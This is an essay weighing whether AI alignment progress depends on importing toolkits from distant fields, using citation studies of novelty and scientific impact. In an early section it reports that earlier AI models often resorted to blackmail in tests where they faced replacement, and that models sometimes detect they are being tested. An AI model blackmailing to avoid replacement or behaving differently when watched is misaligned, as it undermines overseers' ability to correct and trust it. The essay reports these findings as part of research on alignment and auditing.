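# Do alignment breakthroughs depend on importing rare toolkits from distant fields?

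## What does the claim say, and why would alignment need outside methods?

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend. Most now study large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Some researchers and funders expect the field to advance mainly through methods that few of its members know, such as algebraic geometry, statistical physics or complexity theory. One such funder is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that set up a £27 million alignment fund. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (February 2026) says that substantial breakthroughs require "a multidisciplinary effort" that brings in ideas and tools from different fields.

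The field already has its own methods. In the most popular one, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare several answers from a model and mark the ones they prefer. Developers use those preferences to train a second model that scores answers, then train the first model to give answers that score well. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of UK AISI, said in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that the large AI companies also train a general character into the model, use AI systems to help supervise other AI systems (an approach called scalable oversight), and monitor the models closely, partly by looking inside them.

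These methods have had success. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, reports that Anthropic's models became much better behaved over six months of 2025. Earlier models often resorted to blackmail in tests where they faced replacement. Anthropic's researchers made new training examples and prompts aimed at such behaviour, and it fell to essentially zero from Sonnet 4.5 onwards. But Leike describes this as alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. Once they no longer can, many current techniques will not work in the same way.

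Irving describes an experiment in which Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, had pairs of people debate the answer to a physics problem before a judge who did not know the problem. One winning strategy was to make a long, complicated argument with a flaw that neither debater could find. The honest debater could say only that something seemed wrong. Two AI systems debating before a human judge could end up in the same position, and Irving knows of no good solution. Complexity theorists, who study how hard problems are to solve and to check, have worked for decades on the question of when a weak judge can trust a stronger arguer. Overlaps like this lead people to look outside alignment for methods.

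### Toolkits, distant fields and outsiders

A toolkit is a connected set of concepts, methods and results that a trained person can apply to a new problem. Importing a toolkit means using it on another field's problem. In economics, for example, the principal-agent framework describes a principal who delegates a task to an agent with different goals and better information. Economists have used it to work out which contracts keep the agent acting in the principal's interest. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) imports this framework to define the alignment problem.

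Borrowing an analogy is looser than importing a toolkit. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (Reis and La Cava, 2025) draws design principles for alignment from the immune system. For instance, it compares the diversity of antibodies to the use of several detection methods at once. The suggestion may be good, but following it doesn't require knowing how to do immunology.

A field is distant from another if researchers rarely cite the two literatures together. Algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations, is distant from most work on chatbots. An outsider is a researcher whose earlier work lies mostly in another field. Daniel Murfet was an outsider when he left a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at the alignment nonprofit Timaeus. Both labels can change. For example, a field stops being distant once enough people cite it alongside the other.

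### A field without an agreed problem

The philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn used the word "paradigm" for the shared concepts, methods and standards by which a field chooses its puzzles and recognises solutions. A field that doesn't yet have one is pre-paradigmatic. The textbook of CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, calls AI safety pre-paradigmatic because researchers disagree about the core problems and the main threats. *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field* also calls it pre-paradigmatic, because no description of the alignment problem is generally accepted.

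Researchers disagree even about the aim of alignment. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, find that some want systems that reliably do the tasks they are given, some want systems that do not worsen undesirable social trends, and some want to prevent future systems from pursuing their own goals against human interests. These aims can conflict. A technique that makes a model invent fewer facts improves its reliability, but a researcher worried about an AI takeover may object to it because it makes the model more competent.

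Sharkey (2025) disputes the label "pre-paradigmatic" for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* argues that the field inherited almost all its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and older research on neural networks. Sharkey grants that the answer changes if one counts the field as a branch of machine learning. On Sharkey's reading, part of alignment already uses imported methods and ideas, though the import is rather disappointing because computational neuroscience has made limited progress in explaining brains.

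The lack of a paradigm both helps and hinders outsiders. They do not have to master a large body of settled methods first, but a mathematician who asks for a well-posed problem may not get one, and may have no agreed way to tell whether a solution is good.

### Why look outside?

The fullest argument for using outside methods comes from Lau, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing more expertise to bear on alignment*, a write-up of a talk Irving gave in October 2025. They estimate that all alignment research to date amounts to a few thousand person-years, most of it spent on a handful of approaches. They reason that with so few approaches tried, a new one may be more likely to transform the problem than in a mature field, and that economists, physicists or cognitive scientists may see structure that current researchers miss. They also point to theoretical computer science, where single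 ideas have made seemingly impossible problems easy. One of their examples is the PCP theorem, which shows that a checker can verify a suitably rewritten proof by reading only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits.

The PCP theorem is good evidence that a reframing can transform a field, but not that the reframing has to come from a distant field. Complexity theorists proved the theorem, and it concerns a central question of complexity theory.

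Others doubt that alignment needs an idea of this kind. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak expects progress from many rounds of experiments that turn more computing power into better honesty, monitoring and adherence to instructions. He does not believe that the field is missing only one clever idea. Lau and colleagues partly agree. They think that one new idea probably will not be enough, and that several will have to fit together.

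The organisers of PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), a fellowship that has brought researchers from other disciplines into AI safety since 2022, have a somewhat different motive. Brains, evolving populations and economies show complex or intelligent behaviour, and the researchers who study them already understand some of it. The organisers think alignment researchers neglect this knowledge because the disciplines are so far apart, and that people trained in it may notice problems the field has overlooked. They are sceptical of interdisciplinary work for its own sake, and want a specific reason to expect each pairing of disciplines to be useful. They grant that familiarity with machine learning matters, and that natural systems may differ from artificial ones in ways that make the comparison unreliable. The 2026 call for fellows, *Apply to the inaugural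 PIBBSS winter research fellowship*, lists fields from dynamical systems theory to linguistics.

### Three versions of the claim

People who say that alignment needs outside toolkits may mean quite different things, and evidence for one version need not support another.

The strong version of the claim is that alignment breakthroughs require imports from distant fields. A single clear breakthrough made with alignment's own methods would refute it. To support it, someone would have to list breakthroughs before looking into their origins, then find a distant import in nearly every one. The list has to come first because almost any method has an ancestor in some other field, and a determined searcher will find it. UK AISI's wording is slightly weaker than the strong version, since a team of computer scientists and statisticians is also multidisciplinary.

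If a large measured fall in misbehaviour counts as a breakthrough, Leike's results are evidence against the strong version. A defender can reply that the breakthrough that matters is aligning systems more capable than their supervisors, which nobody has done by any method. Leike agrees that this problem remains unsolved. With that definition of a breakthrough, the strong version is a forecast, and the best check on it for now is the record of other sciences.

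The middle version holds that distant imports raise the odds of a breakthrough. Testing it requires comparing success rates for projects with and without such imports, counting the failures. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 projects with a distant import yield 3 breakthroughs and 1,000 projects without one yield 10. Projects without imports would then account for 10 of the 13 breakthroughs, which would refute the strong version, but projects with imports would have a higher success rate, 3% against 1%. A list of famous imports can't show this difference because it doesn't include how many projects were tried. Even a real difference in rates could mislead if abler or better-funded researchers attempt more imports. If projects with imports succeeded no more often than otherwise similar projects without them, that would be evidence against the middle version. Imports could also make a very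 large success more likely while lowering the average result, which might suit a funder with many grants better than a researcher with one career.

The weak version of the claim is that imported methods sometimes help. A single well-documented case would establish it, provided that insiders would not have reached the same result just as soon on their own. Hardly any evidence could refute it, so it gives a funder little guidance on how much to spend.

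### How an import works

To import a toolkit, someone has to see that it matches a problem, translate the problem into the toolkit's terms, test the result on real systems, and get other people to adopt it.

Sparse dictionary learning, a method in interpretability, went through all four. Sharkey, who helped introduce it, recounts that researchers had found that a single neuron in an artificial network often responds to several unrelated things, which makes the network hard to read. One hypothesis was that networks represent more features than they have neurons. Neuroscientists had already considered this possibility for brains, and the match was with their method from the 1990s, which describes each pattern of activity as a combination of a few elements from a large dictionary. The translation was to treat the internal activity of a language model as the data and learn a dictionary for it.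 In tests on real models, many of the dictionary's elements appeared to stand for one recognisable thing each, and from about 2022 the method spread until it dominated interpretability. But interpretability had grown out of the same tradition, so the toolkit did not come from very far away, and the case supports the weak version better than the other two.

Each step can fail separately. To make a match, somebody has to know both fields, or know one and at least have heard about the other. In a simple case from UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda, the people whose judgements train AI models have limited attention and systematic biases, which cognitive scientists know how to study. For translation, Lau and colleagues advise alignment researchers to write problems in the language of each discipline and to state what each formal version captures and misses. The potential gain is large.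 UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* agenda compares it to the gain from the concept of entropy, which made information theory far more tractable.

Testing can expose what a translation left out. For example, Barnes's experiments with human debaters, not a theorem, first revealed the problem of arguments whose flaws can't be found. Adoption may be the hardest step. Irving and colleagues (2026) write in *Sequent* that none of the existing nonprofits working on alignment theory has yet affected how deep learning works at the scale of the most advanced models. They have an interest in saying so because they were announcing a large new organisation to do this, but several of them come from the groups they describe.

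Alignment research can acquire an outside toolkit in three ways. An organisation can recruit someone who has the toolkit and teach them about alignment, as PIBBSS does and as the alignment researcher John Wentworth recommends doing with physicists. It can form a mixed team in which no member needs to know everything. Or an alignment researcher can learn the method, which is roughly what happened with sparse dictionary learning.

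Recruits know the toolkit best, but the way they learn about alignment can reduce their advantage. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) warns that newcomers who train under established researchers absorb those researchers' assumptions about what the problem is. A mixed team depends on frequent contact. Irving and colleagues want their specialists in one organisation partly because, if superintelligence arrives within a few years, groups that compare notes every six months would get very few exchanges before then. An insider already knows the problem, but may never learn enough of the new subject to use more than its introductory results. The choice of route matters for hiring because, if insiders can learn what they need, the middle version of the claim could be true without giving a reason to recruit outsiders.

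### What counts as a breakthrough?

How to measure progress in alignment is an open question, and *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) credits Nora Ammann, a PIBBSS organiser, with pressing it. Three measures are in use, and they can produce different results for the same piece of work.

Citation counts, which measure how often later papers refer to a work, are available for millions of papers in every science, so they are the natural choice for large studies of discovery. But they reflect other researchers' attention, and a paper can attract a lot of it by being wrong in an interesting way. Another measure is adoption, which means that people other than the inventors use the method, ideally the developers of the most capable systems. RLHF clearly meets this standard. Adoption is closer to practice than citation is, though developers may also adopt a method because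 it is cheap or makes a product more pleasant to use.

Alignment researchers ultimately want to reduce risk, which is the hardest outcome to observe. Leike's best available tool is automated auditing, in which one AI system places the model under study in a tempting scenario and tries to draw out bad behaviour, and another judges the transcript. Leike calls the method very imperfect. Models sometimes detect that they are in a test, although Leike thinks this explains little of the measured improvement, and an audit of today's models is weak evidence about superhuman ones. Because the aims Jha and colleagues describe conflict, a result that lowers one kind of risk may also raise another.

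Sparse dictionary learning scores well on the first two measures because it has a large literature and many interpretability researchers use it. But Sharkey describes mixed results when researchers apply it to practical tasks, so its effect on risk is unclear. Conversely, a proof that some family of methods cannot align superhuman systems would give developers nothing to adopt, but Lau and colleagues would still count it as a gain because it would matter for policy and for decisions about whether to deploy such systems.

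## Are the most cited papers built on unusual combinations?

Large citation studies offer a first test of the claim that breakthroughs depend on toolkits from distant fields. In the best-known one, *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013) analyzed 17.9 million research articles from the Web of Science, a database of journal articles and their references. They found that papers citing mostly familiar combinations of earlier work and some unusual ones, meaning work that other papers seldom cite together, were nearly twice as likely as the average paper to be among the most cited. How strongly this supports the claim depends on what the method counts as unusual.

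### How to score a reference list

Uzzi and colleagues used journals as stand-ins for areas of knowledge. A paper that cites one article in a chemistry journal and another in a psychiatry journal counts as combining the two areas. A paper with 20 references contains 190 pairs of references, and each gives a pair of journals. For every pair of journals, they counted how often papers from a given year cited both.

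The raw count is not enough, because two large journals will often appear in the same reference list by chance. To find out how often, Uzzi and colleagues had a program swap citations between papers at random. Each paper kept its number of references and the number of citations it received, with the same spread over the years, but its new references had nothing to do with its subject. They made ten of these randomised networks. The average count across the ten is the expected count for a pair of journals, and the standard deviation measures how much the count varied between networks. The pair's score is then:

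z = (observed − expected) / standard deviation

Suppose that one year's papers cite journals A and B together 12 times, while the randomised networks average 30 times with a standard deviation of 6. The pair's z-score is then (12 − 30) / 6 = −3. The negative score means that papers cite the two journals together less often than expected by chance, so the pair is atypical. A positive score means that the pair is conventional. In the real 1980 data, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored 21.55 with *Experientia* and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

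Uzzi and colleagues summarised each paper's scores with two numbers. The median measures conventionality, and a paper has high conventionality if its median is in the upper half of all papers' medians. The 10th percentile describes the more unusual end of the paper's scores. If it is below zero, at least about a tenth of the paper's pairs are atypical, and the paper has tail novelty.

A single out-of-place reference can give a paper tail novelty. In a list of 20 references, it appears in 19 of the 190 pairs, which is enough to reach the threshold of a tenth. But one such citation is very far from applying another field's toolkit. A paper can also cross disciplines without tail novelty, since many disciplines regularly cite each other. In the 1990s, only 40.1% of the journal pairs that linked different disciplines had a score below zero.

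By these measures, most science is very conventional. Half of the papers from the 1990s had a median score above 99.5, and only 2.67% had a median below zero.

### Which papers became hits?

Uzzi and colleagues defined a hit as a paper in the top 5% by citations eight years after publication. They sorted the papers published from 1990 to 2000 into four groups and calculated each group's hit rate. The last column below is the hit rate multiplied by the group's share of all papers.

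| Kind of paper | Hit rate | Share of papers | Hits per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| High conventionality, tail novelty | 9.11% | 6.7% | 61 |
| High conventionality, no tail novelty | 5.82% | 44% | 256 |
| Low conventionality, tail novelty | 5.33% | 26% | 139 |
| Low conventionality, no tail novelty | 2.05% | 23% | 47 |

Uzzi and colleagues label the four shares only by the colours of the bars in a chart, so matching them to the groups takes some arithmetic. Half of all papers have high conventionality by definition, so the 6.7% and the 44% must belong to the same half, as must the 23% and the 26%, for each pair to add up to about half. Ke, Pan and Mao (2025), in *The geography of novel and atypical research*, repeated the analysis on another database and found almost identical shares, with the smallest group having both high conventionality and tail novelty. Only the order of the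 23% and the 26% remains uncertain. The order in the table gives an overall hit rate of 5.03% and the reverse gives 4.93%, so both fit the 5% definition, and the choice makes little difference to what follows.

Papers with tail novelty had a higher hit rate in both the more conventional half (9.11% against 5.82%) and the less conventional half (5.33% against 2.05%). This comparison tests the middle version of the claim and supports it. But conventionality mattered about as much. Papers with unusual pairs and otherwise unfamiliar reference lists did slightly worse than thoroughly conventional ones. When Uzzi and colleagues divided papers more finely, the hit rate peaked between the 85th and 95th percentiles of conventionality, with or without tail novelty. If the pattern carries over to alignment, a toolkit from another field should do best in a paper that otherwise builds closely on alignment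 literature.

Teams produced this mixture more often than solo authors. Tail novelty appeared in 36.1% of papers with one author, 39.8% with two and 49.7% with three or more, while conventionality did not differ significantly with team size. This is mildly encouraging for mixed teams, although the figures don't measure the downsides for people who work across fields.

### Do hits require an unusual combination?

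Most hits in these data had no tail novelty, which counts against the strong version of the claim. The two groups without it account for 303 of the 503 hits per 10,000 papers, or 60% (63% if the two uncertain shares are swapped). Highly conventional papers with no tail novelty make up about half of all hits. The group with the 9.11% hit rate accounts for only about 12% of hits because it contains few papers.

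Uzzi and colleagues report that 40.7% of papers from the 1990s had tail novelty, but the shares in the published chart add up to at most 32.7%. If 40.7% is right and the smallest group is still 6.7% of papers, then about 54% of hits, still a majority, had no tail novelty.

A defender of the strong version has two good replies. First, hits are too common to be breakthroughs, since 5% of 17.9 million papers is almost 900,000. Uzzi and colleagues found a similar pattern with a 1% cut-off, but that still leaves about 179,000 papers. Second, an import stops looking unusual once people copy it. For example, after interpretability researchers took up sparse dictionary learning, it became routine to cite the older work on dictionaries together with work on language models. A later hit in that line of work would count as conventional even though it relies on an import.

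Both replies weaken the refutation, but neither is evidence for the strong version. The method also errs in the other direction by counting stray citations as novelty, so the share of hits with a real import could be even lower than the roughly 40% that had tail novelty.

### Does the pattern hold up?

Ke and colleagues reproduced the basic result with nearly 38 million papers from the Microsoft Academic Graph. Papers with both high conventionality and tail novelty again had the highest hit rate in every decade from the 1950s to the 2000s. The advantage was smaller, though, with a hit rate of 7.85% for the 1990s compared with 9.11% in the original study. In their data, the rate also fell from 9.08% in the 1960s to 7.37% in the 2000s.

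Ke and colleagues left out conference papers, a serious gap for AI because machine-learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences. *The Innovative Distinctiveness of Prizewinners and their Networks* (2024) covers both journal and conference papers from a third database, OpenAlex, and also reports confirming the main result.

The main objections concern what the scores mean. Boyack and Klavans (2014), in *Atypical combinations are confounded by disciplinary effects*, repeated Uzzi and colleagues' study with fewer papers and a different statistical formula. They also found that highly cited papers were more likely to combine conventionality with novelty, but they noted that this group had the highest hit rate in only 64.4% of the 243 subject categories in the original study. A few journals also had a large influence on the scores. Twenty journals accounted for 15.9% of the pairs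 in their data, and three multidisciplinary journals for 9.4% of all atypical combinations. An immunologist who cites an immunology article in a general science journal may therefore produce an atypical pair without leaving immunology.

*Co-citations in context* (Bradley, Devarakonda and colleagues, 2019) went further and challenged the randomised networks. When the program swaps citations across all of science, it may replace a reference in quantum physics with one in entomology, but real authors rarely cite that way. Roughly 80% of the references in physical science papers are to other physical science papers, and random swaps across the whole database would reduce that to about 35%. When Bradley and colleagues ran one such swap on a set of applied physics papers, the number of references to genetics rose from 1 to 1,496.

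The choice of baseline can reverse the sign of a pair's score. Suppose that journals A and B in the earlier example are both immunology journals, and that the 12 papers citing both are all in immunology. If the program swaps references only among immunology papers, the two journals will often end up in the same reference list. The expected count might then be 30, which gives a z of −3 as before. If the program swaps across all of science, it spreads those references over physics and sociology papers too. The expected count might fall to 3, with a standard deviation of 1.5, which gives a z of +6 for the same 12 papers. In the real immunology data, the scores of 28.6% of journal pairs changed sign when Bradley and colleagues changed the baseline.

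They recalculated the scores for immunology, metabolism and applied physics, allowing swaps only within each set of papers. This baseline fitted actual citation habits much better, usually cutting the mismatch between real and simulated counts by more than half. The universal pattern then disappeared. For papers from 1995, with a 1% cut-off for hits, conventional papers without tail novelty had the highest hit rate in immunology and metabolism. In applied physics, papers with tail novelty and low conventionality had the highest rate.

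Some of these rankings are fragile. Immunology and applied physics had too few papers in the top 1% for a valid significance test, and with a 10% cut-off the leading group in applied physics changed from year to year. The results were steadier in a broader comparison. In immunology and metabolism, hits were consistently more common among conventional papers but had no consistent relation to tail novelty. In applied physics, papers with tail novelty were overrepresented among hits in all 12 combinations of year and cut-off that Bradley and colleagues tried, though the evidence was weak in two.

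The later replications do not answer this objection, because they also swap citations across all of science. That baseline partly suits the claim about alignment, which concerns distant fields, because it gives low scores mainly to pairs from different disciplines. With swaps inside a single field, a negative score may only mean that researchers in two specialties of immunology ignore each other's work. But someone who funds alignment needs to know how novel papers perform in that field, and Bradley and colleagues show that an average over all of science can be a bad guide to a single field. Alignment might resemble applied physics or immunology. Bradley and colleagues also warn that a better-fitting baseline is not necessarily a good one, and that they looked at only three fields.

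### First-ever combinations

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, used a stricter definition of novelty. They looked for pairs of journals that no earlier paper since 1980 had cited together, and gave a new pair more weight if the two journals had little in common. For each journal in a new pair, they listed how often papers in the previous three years had cited it alongside every other journal. They compared the two lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists have the same proportions and 0 when they do not overlap. A paper's novelty is the sum of (1 − similarity) over all its new pairs, so a paper with two new pairs whose similarities are 0.2 and 0.5 scores 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3.

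One of their examples is a 2001 paper on valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder. Doctors had used the drug widely, but nobody knew how it worked. Peter Klein and colleagues connected research on the drug with separate research on histone deacetylase, an enzyme that helps to switch genes off, and showed in experiments that the drug blocks the enzyme. The discovery suggested that the drug might also treat cancer. The paper's references contain 861 journal pairs, of which 9 were new, including *Gene Expression* with the *Journal of Clinical Psychiatry*. Its novelty score of 6.89 was in the top 1% for its field.

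This measure is closer than tail novelty to the idea of a distant import, because 96% of the new pairs joined journals with no subject category in common. New pairs are also much rarer than tail novelty. Wang and colleagues studied 661,643 articles from 2001, and 89% had none. They called the top 1% in each field highly novel. They then followed every paper's citations for 15 years, allowing for differences in field, number of authors, international collaboration and reference list length.

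Highly novel papers were riskier. Their citation counts were 18% more dispersed than those of papers with no new pair. Their odds of being in the top 10% rather than the middle 80% were 18% higher, and their odds of being in the bottom 10% were 15% higher. Their odds of reaching the top 1% were 57% higher. If 10 in 1,000 papers with no new pair get that far, about 16 in 1,000 highly novel ones do.

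Highly novel papers were riskier, but they still received about 16% more citations on average than comparable papers with no new pair. In Fleming's 2001 study of patents, which Wang and colleagues cite, unfamiliar combinations led to fewer citations on average, but with more variation. So it is unclear whether a funder has to accept a lower average in return for a better chance of a very large success.

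These results support the middle version of the claim better than the strong one. Few papers make a new combination, so the rest still produce most of the successes. Applying the estimated odds to each group's share of papers implies that papers with no new pair make up roughly 87% of the top 1%.

Recognition also came late. Within the first two years, highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited, and they had a clear advantage only from the fourth year. They also appeared in journals with impact factors (the average number of recent citations per article) about 17% lower. Lin, Evans and Wu looked at a different outcome and found an even longer delay. Atypical papers were nearly twice as likely to displace the work they built on, but this took ten years or longer. Anyone who judges alignment grants by citations after two years will therefore tend to undervalue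 the novel ones. The delay is also a problem in itself if very capable AI systems arrive within a few years, as some alignment researchers expect.

Most of the extra citations came from other fields. Highly novel papers had 95% higher odds of being in the top 1% by citations from outside their own field, but there was no significant difference for citations from inside it. Wang and colleagues suggest that a field may resist new approaches to its own problems. Whatever the reason, a funder who wants to advance alignment specifically cannot count on getting the full benefit of novelty. A paper that applies statistical physics to neural networks could become famous among physicists and change little in alignment.

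Researchers disagree about which score captures novelty better. Wang and colleagues think theirs is more reliable than the one from Uzzi and colleagues. But Bornmann and colleagues (2019), in *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?*, compared both scores with experts' assessments of papers. They recommend a version of the Uzzi score and question the Wang score. The Uzzi score did less well in *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* (2026), where a score based on the papers' text agreed better with experts' labels. Critics cited in *A review on the novelty measurements of academic papers* (2025) object that the Uzzi score overlaps with interdisciplinarity. That overlap is not a serious drawback for a question about distant fields, but it means the score may miss new ideas that stay within one discipline.

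### Would adding novelty produce more hits?

All of these studies compare existing papers. They show that papers with unusual combinations are more often highly cited, but they don't show that adding an unusual combination to a given project would make it do better.

Such a comparison can be misleading, as the length of the reference list shows. In the analysis that gives the 57% figure, a paper with twice as many references has about 2.3 times the odds of reaching the top 1%. This relationship is stronger than the one with high novelty, but nobody would expect to double a paper's chances by padding its bibliography. Long reference lists are probably more common in papers on ambitious projects or broad topics. Unusual references may be too, or they may be more common in papers by more capable and better-funded authors.

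Although Wang and colleagues admit that they cannot measure a paper's quality directly, they argue that if novel papers were simply better, it would be hard to explain why they are cited slowly at first and appear in less prominent journals. This is a good argument against the simplest explanation, but it doesn't rule out others. For example, a paper that draws on two literatures can attract readers from both, so it may be cited more without containing a better idea. That would fit the finding that the extra citations come from other fields.

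Reference lists are also an imperfect record of where ideas came from, because authors choose references partly to persuade readers. Uzzi and colleagues mention that Newton presented the laws of gravitation in conventional geometry, although the newly invented calculus had been important in working them out. A modern paper may likewise have a conventional reference list even if its method is unconventional.

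These databases also omit projects that never led to a publication, such as a researcher's failed two-year attempt to apply algebraic geometry to language models. Novel projects may also have more trouble getting funded. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment at a medical school in which Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel research proposals. If novel projects have to be unusually good to get funded, the ones that reach publication will look better than novel projects in general.

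For a more direct test, a funder could take a group of similar alignment projects before they begin, randomly choose half, and pay for each of those to work with a specialist from a distant field. Comparing all the projects several years later, including those that published nothing, would show whether the specialists made a difference.

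## Do breakthroughs come from outsiders or from within a field?

A paper's reference list shows which literatures it draws on, but not whether its authors were new to the field they wrote for. Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, studied both and found that papers did especially well when researchers published far from their usual field. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?*, argue instead that breakthroughs usually replace a dominant idea from within its own field, and that wide borrowing makes this less likely. The two groups disagree less than it seems, because they measure success differently and look for outsiders in different places.

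### Surprising contents and surprising contexts

Shi and Evans wanted to find papers that other scientists could not have predicted. They used 19.9 million biomedical papers, 541,448 physics papers and 6.5 million US patents, and described each paper by its contents (its subject keywords) and its contexts (the journals and conferences it cites). They used a hypergraph, in which one link can join any number of items, so a paper's five keywords stay together. An ordinary network links items two at a time, so it would break the five keywords into ten pairs.

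Their model gives each keyword a set of probabilities over hidden dimensions, which roughly match scientific fields. It measures how well a group of keywords fits together by multiplying their probabilities within each dimension and adding up the products. A paper's surprise is the negative logarithm of that sum for its keywords. Suppose there are two dimensions and keywords A and B have probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2). Their fit is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so the surprise is 0.30. If keyword C has probabilities of (0.1, 0.9), its fit with A is 0.18, and the surprise rises to 1.71. The model treats cited journals in the same way.

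Shi and Evans trained the model on earlier years and tested it on pairs of combinations, one from a real paper in the following year and one random. It rated the real combination as more likely in 98% of cases for biomedical keywords and 99% for biomedical journals.

A hit here is a paper in the top 10% by citations for its year, a looser cutoff than the 5% that Uzzi and colleagues used. Biomedical papers with the most surprising contents were twice as likely as a random paper to be hits, and those with the most surprising contexts were four times as likely. Nearly half of the papers that were highly surprising in both ways were hits.

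Surprising contexts are closer to what people mean by a distant import. In 1997, for instance, Altschul and colleagues published a computer program that searches databases of proteins and DNA. The paper's contents were ordinary (15th percentile for surprise), but it drew on both computing and biology, which put its contexts in the 97th percentile. It became one of the 15 most cited papers ever.

Nobel-winning papers in medicine showed a different pattern. Their contents were surprising, but their contexts were less surprising than average. Shi and Evans think this is because disciplines give out the awards and undervalue work that crosses their borders. Another possible explanation is that the most important discoveries depend less on crossing disciplines than citation counts suggest. The data don't show which explanation is right.

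### Careers, teams and expeditions

Shi and Evans used the same model to compare three ways of bringing fields together. A researcher has a surprising career if they have published in an unusual mix of venues. A team is surprising if its members' combined publications cover such a mix. In what Shi and Evans call an expedition, researchers publish in a venue far from those where they have published before. Expeditions come closest to the idea of an outsider bringing a toolkit to another field.

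Expeditions predicted hits best. Biomedical papers from the most surprising expeditions were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be hits, and the chance of a hit was higher even when neither the team nor its members' careers were unusual. The link was stronger in physics. This seems hard to reconcile with the pivot penalty, the fall in impact as authors move further from their earlier research. One possible explanation is that failed expeditions are missing from the data.

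One of the journal's reviewers raised that problem when the manuscript still had the title *Science and Technology Advance through Surprises Produced by Expeditions of Outsiders*. The reviewer suspected that many surprising combinations are crackpot ideas that peer review removes. Suppose that insiders and outsiders each submit 1,000 papers. Journals publish 900 of the insiders' papers, of which 90 become hits, and 200 of the outsiders' papers, of which 70 become hits. Outsiders then have a higher hit rate than insiders among published papers (35% against 10%) but a lower one among submitted papers (7% against 9%). Shi and Evans accept that they could not study rejected papers. In reply to another reviewer, they agreed that it was too early to base policy on their method.

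The expedition measure may also count prestige as distance. A general journal such as *Nature* belongs partly to many fields, so the formula places it at some distance from every specialist journal. A cell biologist who publishes there will appear to have published outside their field, and papers in such journals tend to be highly cited whatever their authors' backgrounds. Shi and Evans calculated the hit rates by sorting papers into groups and counting the hits in each, which doesn't remove this effect.

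### Measuring displacement

Li and colleagues observe that the number of papers has grown enormously while breakthroughs have remained rare. If breakthroughs came from combining existing ideas, more ideas should have produced more breakthroughs. Li and colleagues analysed 41 million journal articles published between 1965 and 2024 and continued the work in *Innovation by Displacement* (2025).

Their measure of success is the disruption index, which Funk and Owen-Smith introduced for patents in 2017. For any paper, let i be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, j the number that cite both, and k the number that cite only the references. The index is then:

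D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

For example, if i is 60, j is 20 and k is 120, then D = (60 − 20) / 200 = 0.2. The index runs from −1 to 1. A positive score means that later authors mostly cite the paper without citing the work it built on. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the paper has displaced that earlier work. Most papers score close to zero, and anything above 0.02 is in the top 5%.

An important paper can have a low score. The 2001 draft of the human genome scores −0.005 because later papers cite it together with earlier genetics research. Still, the index agrees with expert opinion to some extent. Papers that won Nobel prizes average 0.10, and nine landmark papers that *Nature*'s editors chose for the journal's 150th anniversary average 0.15.

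### Does borrowing widely reduce disruption?

Li and colleagues measured atypicality with Uzzi and colleagues' journal-pair scores, reversing the sign so that a higher number means a more atypical paper. More atypical papers were less disruptive on average in the sciences, the social sciences and the humanities, in every period, and for small and large teams.

The pattern could simply reflect differences between researchers. To check, Li and colleagues compared two versions of the same work, usually a preprint and the later journal article, for 3,382 papers. When revision made the references more atypical, the paper's disruption score tended to fall, by about 0.0009 for each point of atypicality. Their second paper reported the same slope after they cut the set to 2,461 pairs. The effect is small, since a paper would have to become 60 points more atypical to lose about 0.05. That is roughly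 the distance between Alan Turing's very conventional 1936 paper on computation and one of the most atypical papers in the data.

Part of the fall may also come from how the index is calculated. Revision often lengthens a paper's reference list, in one example from 18 references to 33. Suppose the paper with a score of 0.2 gains one famous reference during revision. Ten of the 60 papers that used to count as citing the paper alone also cite the famous work, so i falls to 50 and j rises to 30. Another 200 papers cite the famous work but not the paper, so k rises to 320. The score is now (50 − 30) / 400 = 0.05, although the paper's idea is the same. Li and colleagues repeated the test with another measure of breadth and got the same result. But in their first paper that measure was the largest distance between any two fields in the reference list, which also tends to grow as the list gets longer.

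The result conflicts with the earlier finding by Lin, Evans and Wu that atypical papers were nearly twice as likely to displace the work they built on. Two of those three also wrote the new papers, and they explain that the earlier study used the median of a paper's pair scores, while the new one uses the most unusual tenth. So whether atypical papers appear more or less disruptive depends on how one summarises their reference lists. Papers with a thoroughly unusual list seem to be more disruptive. Otherwise conventional papers with a few unusual references, the kind Uzzi and colleagues found most likely to become hits, seem to be less so.

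### Do new ideas replace old ones in the same field?

For each paper, Li and colleagues identified the most-cited reference, which usually accounts for most of the index. Among about 50,000 highly disruptive and well-cited papers, 52% shared at least one of 292 field labels with that reference. They compare this with the 1.4% expected if the labels were random. Since researchers mostly cite their own field anyway, the figure for papers that displaced nothing would be a more useful comparison. Almost half of the disruptive papers shared no field label with the work they displaced.

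Comparing titles and abstracts gives better evidence. Among disruptive papers, those with higher disruption scores were closer in topic to their most-cited reference. The size of this effect is unclear. After adjusting for field, date and other differences, Li and colleagues estimated in their first paper that going from the lowest to the highest disruption score raises similarity by about 5 percentile points. In their second paper, which used a larger set of highly cited papers, they estimated 29 points.

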